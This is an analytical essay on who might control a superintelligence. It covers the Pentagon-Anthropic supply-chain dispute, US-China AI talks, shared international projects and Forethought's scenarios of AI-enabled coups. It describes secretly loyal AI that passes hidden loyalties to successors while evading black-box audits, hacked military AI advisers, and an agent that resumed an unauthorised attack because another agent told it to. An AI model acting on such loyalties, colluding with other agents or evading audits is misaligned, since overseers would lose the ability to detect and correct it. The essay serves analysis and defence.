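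Congress could lawfully nationalise the AI companies by passing a statute, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to compensate their owners. Anthropic, only one of three leading laboratories, was valued at more than a trillion dollars when it floated in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report. The government could avoid paying that compensation by starting its own project. Rendall and colleagues recount that a congressional commission on China recommended one in 2024, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project would still need chips and researchers, and the companies have most of both.

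The steel case of 1952 shows that American courts can stop a seizure. Truman took over the mills in April, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. That is fast for a court but could be slow in an intelligence explosion. It would also be harder for a court to verify that the government had returned a model than a steel mill, because officials could have kept a copy.

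Chinese firms have much less room to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, and the mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian resources. The state also has people inside some companies. In 2021, for example, a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a board seat. If a Chinese company built the first superintelligence, China's leaders could probably claim it within days of finding out, but they would still depend on the company's engineers to tell them what they had built and to make it work.

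### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to set the terms for military use of AI by contract, and the dispute went to court. The military was already using Anthropic's model Claude on classified systems, reportedly including in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera). Anthropic's terms ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared that its products posed a supply-chain risk. This chronology comes from the appeal court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*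 (2026).

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her ruling let the Pentagon stop buying Claude, but not punish the company more widely for saying no. On 25 September a federal appeal court in Washington upheld the second designation by two to one. The outcomes differed partly because of the statutes' wording. The first statute covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

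The majority accepted that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. It cited Claude's refusal to help researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a planned operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate in combat, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version it had delivered. The judges still thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

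That reasoning matters beyond procurement because a government can have the weights on its own machines and still find that the developer's training determines which orders the model will follow. To gain full command of the model, the government would have to retrain it or make the developer do so.

The dispute was still unresolved in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court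 has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays a CNBC interview. He complained that the company's terms prevented battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two the court described.

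So far the government has won the right to exclude a supplier but has not made Anthropic change its terms. Exclusion is a useful threat while several companies have models of similar quality, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor and the excluded firm loses business. It would be nearly useless against the only company with a superintelligence, because the government would be depriving itself of the most powerful system in the world. The government would then have to accept the company's terms or use one of the harsher routes.

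### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the whole process. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on the technology within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring.

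The administration and the companies set dates for some of these promises at a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same January date, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

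None of this gives the government command of a model, or even gives an official the power to stop one. Auditors who know what a laboratory has built could still help if the government later wanted control, because they could make officials less likely to learn of a superintelligence from the news. That depends on what the auditors must tell the government. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

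### The case for democracies getting there first

If a government is going to hold a superintelligence, many people would rather it were a democratic one. Aschenbrenner argues for this in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and Amodei makes a related argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Both believe that someone will build very powerful AI soon, so a democracy that held back would only let another country go first. Aschenbrenner thinks China could catch up by stealing American algorithms and building power stations and data centres faster than the United States. But if China is not yet racing, an American race may persuade it to start, creating the competition that both arguments assume.

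The argument also assumes that getting superintelligence first brings a decisive strategic advantage, or at least a lasting one. Such an advantage is doubtful against a prepared nuclear power but much more plausible against everyone else.

Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with AI-controlled police and soldiers could stay in power indefinitely. Amodei shares this fear. He expects AI to improve health by default but sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy in the same way, so he thinks democracies have to work for that result. The comparison between democracies and dictatorships is the strongest part of the case, because a government that faces elections, courts and a free press has ways to discover its mistakes and replace the people who made them. But it compares regimes as they are now, before either has a superintelligence.

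The democracies must also be able to control what they build. Aschenbrenner says a large lead would help, because the leader could slow down at the most dangerous stage and spend the time on safety. But the top American laboratories are nearly level, so a national lead over China would not let any one of them slow down without falling behind the others, unless the government made them slow down too.

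In the strategy Amodei calls an "entente", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, delay its adversaries' access to them and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become more isolated, until they preferred the same bargain to holding out. Amodei's plan relies more on offering benefits than Aschenbrenner's does, but the coalition would still be too powerful for its adversaries to resist.

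### Why the race might defeat its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman respond in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous. A system able to overpower a great power would give rivals a strong reason to attack first, and would gravely threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever directed the system could become as dominant over fellow citizens as the state was over foreigners.

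Katzke and Futerman also think the two governments are in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that nobody raced and races only because it fears the other will. They dispute that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

An invented example shows what separates the two. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 6, a race by both sides at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Restraint is then worth 10p on average, while racing is worth

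6p + 2(1 − p) = 4p + 2

Restraint is better than racing if p, the probability that the other side also shows restraint, is above one third, so inspections that make each side more confident in the other could stop the race. If the value of racing alone rises from 6 to 12, racing becomes worth 10p + 2. That is always more than the 10p from restraint, so racing is better however much each side trusts the other.

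The outcome therefore depends on whether governments think winning alone would be worse than nobody racing. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think so, but a president who considers alignment an engineering detail may disagree. Their argument is also weaker against someone who expects a large but not decisive advantage, which might be well worth having without frightening rivals enough to provoke an attack.

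### Whether a democracy would stay one

Amadori and colleagues point out that a state which wins the race may not remain internally stable. Secrecy is one reason to worry. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Truman, who had been vice-president for almost three months, learned its purpose only after he became president. A secret AI project could likewise leave most legislators knowing too little to ask the right questions. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose merging the laboratories into a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. A merger would remove the checks that exist when several companies can expose or outbid one another and their employees can leave for a competitor.

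The "any lawful use" standard in the Anthropic dispute is reasonable if the law contains adequate limits, and an elected government can fairly object to a private company adding its own. But legislators wrote much of today's surveillance law when watching everybody would have taken an impossible number of analysts. An AI that could read every message would make it practical to do things that nobody had bothered to forbid. A democracy could lose much of its freedom this way without any official breaking the law.

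A democratic holder still differs from a dictatorial one, because a democracy can pass new laws before it has a superintelligence and can split control of the system between institutions. A dictatorship has little reason to do either. The argument for democracies getting superintelligence first is strongest if those limits are already in place, and a race makes that less likely.

### Whether China is racing

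*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities. But it also finds that AGI does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. It describes the Chinese approach as a messy mix that is still developing. Rendall and colleagues similarly conclude that China does not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence".

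Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues. A company can pursue AGI without a state programme, as US companies do, but the Chinese government could adopt that goal as its own more easily than the US government could. China's 2025 "AI Plus" plan concentrates on spreading existing AI through industry and public services, which fits poorly with an all-out race to superintelligence, though a country could do both.

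Chip purchases are also some evidence that China is not in a desperate hurry. Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced processor they can get with an export licence, while China tries to develop its own. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A government in a desperate hurry would presumably buy whatever chips it could, but it might also refuse them to avoid depending on a rival that could cut off the supply. Bessent also has an interest in saying that American export controls work.

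The public evidence therefore counts against an all-out Chinese race in 2026. It is weaker evidence against a secret programme, and it could be out of date within months.

CNAS also doubts that getting AGI first would automatically make either country dominant. That country would still have to use AGI to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives could, and it might not always manage to. CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could shift power: economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. It then follows the two governments' choices through four phases, from both pursuing AGI to both having it. If AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, the governments may not know which phase they are in.

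CNAS advises the United States to combine competition with diplomacy. It says the country should keep its technology from helping China, track the inputs to AGI and put the subject on the agenda of talks with Beijing. The United States should also run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first. CNAS accepts that rivalry and coordination will be in constant tension. But preparing to sabotage or steal a rival's project would make it harder to convince that rival that talks were sincere. CNAS's scenarios are planning aids, not forecasts, because they assume that AGI exists or is imminent and rely on what CNAS calls "informed speculation".

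### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. In September they agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Despite its name, the dialogue covers AI in general, because the Trump administration has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

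Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

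The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. During the same visit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

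These talks could keep a misunderstanding from starting a war. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese military network, a prompt warning from Washington might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the break-in. But the talks do not limit what either side may build. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. A fourth summit was due in Miami in December.

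### Shared holders

Several states could also hold a superintelligence together. The hard part is designing an institution that can make decisions without letting any member use the system alone. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought suggest Intelsat as a precedent. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites.

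Its members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States began with 61% of the votes, but important proposals needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held, or 73.5%. The United States could therefore block any proposal but needed some partners' support to pass an important one. The Western European members together held 30.5%, so they could also block important proposals by voting together. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 tied votes to use of the system and capped each member's share at 40%.

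For AGI, such rules might give Washington and its allies each enough control to make joining worthwhile. MacAskill and Hadshar see Intelsat as proof that states can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. Sceptics can point out that the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik. A second superintelligence project would be a more serious problem than a second satellite network, because it would restart the race that the first project was meant to end.

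*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes a more ambitious proposal to prevent this. One international body would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The paper explicitly leaves aside whether the moratorium is politically feasible.

It would also need verification. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit describes a scheme that might provide it. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could check these against the snapshots to see whether the run had followed the rules. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that no one could assemble a large hidden stock.

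The scheme would be less effective against older chips without the software, or against a country that made its own chips. Better algorithms would also weaken it. If they cut the computation needed for a given performance threefold each year, then in three years a model that takes 27,000 chips to train today could be trained on 1,000. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, and the permitted limit would have to keep falling.

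A council vote would give member states formal authority over the project, but the system might obey someone else. Designers could require several member states to approve important instructions with separate cryptographic keys, so that no one country could issue them alone. But the country hosting the data centre could still send soldiers into it. Dividing the hardware between countries would reduce that danger, but it would also slow the work and give thieves more places to attack.

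The members would also have to agree on who gives up what first. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority over atomic energy, with inspections and no veto over punishing violators. The United States offered to surrender its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed. A leader in AI would face the same choice between keeping its lead until inspectors were in place and giving it up on trust, but it could also secretly keep a copy of any weights it handed over.

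## A company, or a few people inside a company or government

A superintelligence that legally belongs to a company or a government might in practice obey only a few of the people there. A chief executive could use it against the company's board, or a president against the legislature. A company's leaders could also use it together to put the company beyond any state's control. People who tried such things in the past needed help from many others, who could refuse.

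### Why rulers have needed other people

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Their helicopters needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. This delayed the troops by 40 minutes and gave lawmakers time to reach the building, according to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025). Another colonel was ordered to bring the lawmakers out, but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers ordered to seize the election commission's servers went to a convenience store and ate instant noodles. About two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, the Assembly voted to end martial law.

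In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, and both sides appealed, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. The court noted that his plan was not very sophisticated. Other army units did obey, and the police chief sent officers to the Assembly but would not arrest its members. Scattered refusals can evidently stop a poorly planned coup, but a better-prepared president might have chosen colonels who were more likely to obey.

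Soldiers also have less noble reasons to refuse. In *Seizing power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that officers mostly back the side they expect to win, whatever their politics. Plotters therefore try to convince other officers that the coup has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. In the failed Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but they were almost certain their troops would disobey, so they called off their attack on parliament.

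The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of this but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, senior officers who had sympathised with a coup abandoned it when the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered them to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station, but the president addressed the nation through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded their tanks.

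A simple calculation, which comes from neither author, shows how expectations and convictions can both matter. Suppose an officer gains 1 by backing the winning side, loses 1 by backing the losing side, and values keeping his oath to the constitution at v. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining it is worth 2p − 1 on average and staying loyal is worth 1 − 2p + v. He joins when

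p > 1/2 + v/4

An officer with no convictions (v = 0) joins once he thinks the coup will probably succeed. One with v = 1 has to be more than 75% sure, and one with v = 2 never joins.

An AI soldier need not weigh any of this. It could be trained to obey one commander even when the coup looks likely to fail or, if the training works, to refuse illegal orders even when the coup looks certain to succeed. Every copy of a model has the same training, so the people who choose that training would decide in advance whether thousands of AI soldiers join a coup, a decision human soldiers used to make for themselves.

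### How AI could replace cooperation

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power illegitimately, relying on AI in place of human supporters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed study of how one might happen. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three developments that would make a coup more likely: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities.

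A loyal AI workforce could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a company trains AI systems that work as engineers to follow any legal instruction, because managers think further ethical limits would slow the work. In another, an army facing a foreign threat hurriedly buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies what they should do when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out illegal orders that soldiers would have refused.

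Secretly loyal AI systems would be useful to someone who could not demand obedience openly. An executive might have AI systems train their successors to serve him while appearing to serve their users. Those successors could train the next generation the same way, until systems loyal to him were working in ministries and armies. Today this would take a lot of technical work by people who might object or reveal the plan, but Forethought worries that AI will take over that work.

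Exclusive access means a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has. Rising costs and faster progress could reduce the number of leading AI developers. Within each developer, executives could restrict the best models on security grounds while keeping unlimited access themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one developer might be able to run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies of an AI that needed as little computation as a human brain, each working about five times as many hours as a human. The estimate is extremely rough, but even a thousandth of that capacity would give one person the equivalent of at least 5 million expert workers.

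These developments reinforce one another. Somebody with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could plant loyalties in an AI system that outsiders could not find, and that system could then help them while deliberately giving everyone else worse advice.

AI companies have already handed much of their own work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read roughly 50 of them. People still set the overall direction and decide which models to release. The paper's concern is misaligned agents, but employees who see so little of the work would also be less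 likely to notice an executive misusing the agents.

### Routes to power

Forethought describes several ways in which a small group could turn these advantages into control of a country.

| Route | Who might take it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Giving orders to loyal military AI | A head of state or senior commander | Autonomous forces that put one person's orders above the law |
| Using a secret loyalty | An executive at an AI developer | Armed forces that rely on that developer's AI |
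| Hacking military AI | A few people with exclusive cyber capabilities | Autonomous forces with weaknesses in common |
| Building a private force | The head of a dominant company, or an official who abuses procurement | Automated factories that nobody else inspects |
| Dismantling checks from within | An elected leader | AI that replaces officials or gives the leader a large political advantage |

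Most of these routes depend on robots that can replace soldiers, and no army has nearly enough of them. But plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. Some have carried out successful coups with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

A private military force looks hardest to build in the near future. A factory needs land, machinery, electricity and parts from other companies, and a government can notice any of these. A private force is more plausible if a company already has a large robot industry for peaceful purposes and can quickly convert it to military use.

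An elected leader could start dismantling checks on his power sooner, because that doesn't require robots. As with surveillance, AI could supply the labour to use legal powers that now go mostly unused, so a president could investigate every opponent's taxes and permits while leaving supporters alone. He could replace civil servants who leak information or delay his orders with AI systems that don't, even in bodies meant to restrain him, such as an electoral commission. If taxes on AI companies came to pay for most of the state, he would also have less reason to keep citizens prosperous. Forethought compares this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often become less accountable. Each step might be legal, or at least arguably so, which means military officers might never have to decide whether to allow a coup.

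AI could also help with a traditional military coup. In another of Forethought's examples, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it. They use it to tell every officer at once that the army supports the coup and that resistance is pointless, which would be a very effective way of "making a fact".

### One case from start to finish

In Forethought's fullest example, set in 2030, the US government merges frontier AI development into one project and gives its director, the fictional Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. On the advice of an AI that only he can use, he has his AI workforce make all future systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on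 to the next. Outside testers don't detect it because their expertise in such techniques is far behind the project's. The armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communication networks that run on his systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves hardly needs any accomplices. If a plot requires 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that nobody does is only 0.6%. With five people, it is 77%. Real plotters choose people they trust, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but every employee Reeves replaces is one fewer who might go to a journalist or Congress.

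An insider plotting to seize power through a secretly loyal AI is easiest to stop while human researchers still do the work, because any of them could refuse to help or report him. Once AI has replaced them, people outside the project would have to detect a loyalty that its best AI is trying to hide. Safeguards therefore have to be in place before a developer automates its research, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already partly automated theirs.

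Reeves's task is easier in the story because his project has no competitor. But in late 2026 three companies have models of similar quality, and a rival's AI might find what government testers missed. The story also assumes his AI systems stay loyal to him throughout. If they had goals of their own, he could end up giving power to an AI that didn't need him.

### Sovereign companies and captured ones

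A company could become an independent political power while its owners, directors and managers continued to govern it together. The English East India Company, founded as a trading business in 1600, came close to this. By the early nineteenth century it commanded more than 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. The British government took over its Indian territories in 1858, after many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled.

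An AI company that had solved alignment could use robot soldiers without fearing a mutiny. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its own research and then most other work, earns trillions of dollars and builds an enormous robot industry. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones and uses them to take over the country.

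A company that controlled the first superintelligence would depend on the state for a long time before it could defy the government. Its data centres would stand on the state's territory, and officials could cut off their electricity, freeze the company's bank accounts or nationalise it. The company could more plausibly gain some of the freedom of a state, without needing an army, by making the government depend on it. If the armed forces, the tax office and most businesses ran on its AI, the government might hesitate to enforce any law the company disliked.

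If a private company builds the first superintelligence, one or a few executives capturing the company seems considerably more likely than the company as a whole openly defying the state. Capture requires much less than sovereignty, because a chief executive who already commands the AI workforce only has to keep that command when others try to take it away. At the beginning, he can also rely on the state to protect him as the lawful head of a business. The company's own board, shareholders and staff would be the first to lose their power.

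Governments would need different protections against a powerful company than against a few people inside one. Antitrust law and limits on the state's dependence on one supplier would restrain a company that had become too powerful, but they would do little about an executive at a medium-sized company who had quietly taken control of its best model. To guard against that, the company would have to require different people's approval for training, testing and running a model.

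### The founders' own fears

OpenAI's founders worried from the beginning that one person or a small group could take control of the company. In September 2017, two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, emailed Elon Musk, who wanted to be chief executive and would also have been a major shareholder. They warned that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but they thought his behaviour in the negotiations showed how important it was to him. They wrote that part of OpenAI's purpose was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", according to Futurism.

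Musk had the same fear about a competitor, Google's laboratory DeepMind. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Sutskever and Brockman recalled his concern that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. Musk answered their 2017 email by telling them to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit or do something on their own. The correspondence became public because Musk later sued OpenAI.

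These people were bargaining over jobs and shares, so they had reasons to exaggerate one another's ambition. Still, the emails show that when a leading AI company was being designed, years before it had a famous product, it was already a practical concern that one person might control AGI.

Sam Altman became chief executive of OpenAI instead of Musk, and the nonprofit's board kept the power to dismiss him. When it did so in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The employees overruled the board, which had formal authority, and decided who ran the company, as soldiers often decide who runs a country. A chief executive with an AI workforce would not have needed their support.

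### Rules, and models that refuse

Developers can write rules against helping with a coup and train their models to follow them. Anthropic included such rules in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse as a soldier or an official might, even if the order comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the person seeking power is acting openly, and whether courts, elections or the press can still hold that person to account. OpenAI promises in its Model Spec not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes, a promise that leaves more to interpretation.

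AI models often help people who want to take power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 23.6% of requests to gain power by taking it from another party. They refused more often when that party was a society (41.3%) than when it was an individual (13.8%), but they still gave some help with most attempts to take power from a society. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models, so a plotter with a choice of models could pick the most compliant one.

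The results don't show that the models would assist a real coup. The requests named no illegal methods, so some may have been harmless, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) describes a related test that drew on more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states. Most of the 17 models tested would help with such operations at least some of the time.

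Even perfectly reliable rules would only constrain models trained to follow them. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. An executive who can order a training run can also order a model trained without the rules. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but expects the safeguards to help anyway, because other powerful people might resist their removal, and someone who would seize power if it were easy might not bother if it took years of work.

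The hardest choice is which orders military AI should obey. Forethought wants it to refuse unlawful orders, and control to be divided so that nobody commands enough machines for a coup. Commanders have reason to worry that a machine will wrongly refuse a lawful order in battle, a concern the Pentagon raised in its dispute with Anthropic. Somebody also has to decide what the law requires, and if every machine deferred to the same court or committee, that body could stage a coup itself.

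South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon's use of martial law gravely violated the constitution. Colonel Kim had only minutes to act. He refused permission because the people requesting it had not given him a clear purpose, so he didn't have to settle the constitutional question. An AI could follow the same kind of rule. Requiring a stated purpose and a second official's approval would probably work better than expecting AI to interpret a constitution during a crisis, although a president with one loyal accomplice could meet both requirements.

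Human refusal may also be harder to overcome than AI refusal because people differ from one another. Yoon's orders had to go through many officers with different temperaments and information. A thousand copies of one model would probably all reach the same conclusion, so one convincing lie could persuade them all. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent resumed an attack it had considered unauthorised merely because another agent told it to go ahead.

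People who fear a superintelligence that obeys no one also object that a model that can refuse its commander is harder to correct if its own judgement is wrong. Developers could reduce this danger by training the model to decline to take part without ever resisting or deceiving the people in charge.

### Audits and outside evaluators

Rules don't protect against a secretly loyal model that only pretends to follow them. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, mention a widely used model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which users noticed in July 2025 searching for the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner. xAI explained that the model had inferred it should agree with the company. If so, this was not a secret loyalty as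 Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines the term, because nobody created it intentionally. It was also easy to catch, since users could see the searches.

A deliberate loyalty could be much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to one politician in several fairly small models. Auditors who could only question the models missed the loyalty unless they knew which politician it favoured, but checks of the training data revealed the tampering. An auditor who can only talk to the finished model may therefore offer little protection, and a company that wants others to trust an audit should let the auditor see how it made the model.

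In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think that current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme for someone in the sophisticated way Reeves's systems do, but may gain both soon. They recommend securing the computers used for training, auditing the data, examining the finished model and monitoring it in use. All four approaches remain underdeveloped, and an insider can weaken each of them. A chief executive might have the authority to grant himself access to the computers, choose which data the auditors see or turn off the monitoring.

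Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but answer to someone else, could make this harder. They could inspect training records as the company creates them and talk informally with employees. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident arrived only after the damage was done, but evaluators who had been at OpenAI since May might have heard about the agents' message board from the team that saw it.

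Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. They would also need AI to read most of the records, and if they used the company's own models, a secretly loyal system could end up inspecting itself. Above all, the company could ask them to leave. Having them report regularly to several outside bodies would give some protection, because those bodies would notice if the reports stopped. Some of the bodies should be outside the executive branch, in case the evaluators discover a plot by the president.

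### Several suppliers and shared access

Governments could buy military AI from several independent companies, so that a secret loyalty built into one company's systems would not affect the whole army. But if a few battalions can carry out a coup, a third of the machines might be enough when the rest do nothing. To stop the coup, the remaining systems would need orders to defend the constitution, and commanders willing to give them. The suppliers would also have to be independent in practice, because if they all used the same company's AI to write their software, that company could compromise every one of them.

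When several developers are at the frontier, competition encourages them to rush, and each additional laboratory gives thieves another target. A single project might be safer in both respects, but Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, because outsiders would have no comparable AI with which to check the project's work.

Sharing access to the most powerful capabilities would prevent one person from having them alone, but it would also put them within reach of more criminals, terrorists and hostile states. Suppose each organisation with access to a dangerous capability has a 1% chance of misusing it or letting it leak. With ten organisations, there is about a 10% chance that at least one does so, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. The protection against a coup probably doesn't grow in the same way, since a second or third independent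 organisation may already be able to expose the first. That favours sharing the most dangerous capabilities with a few organisations that can watch one another.

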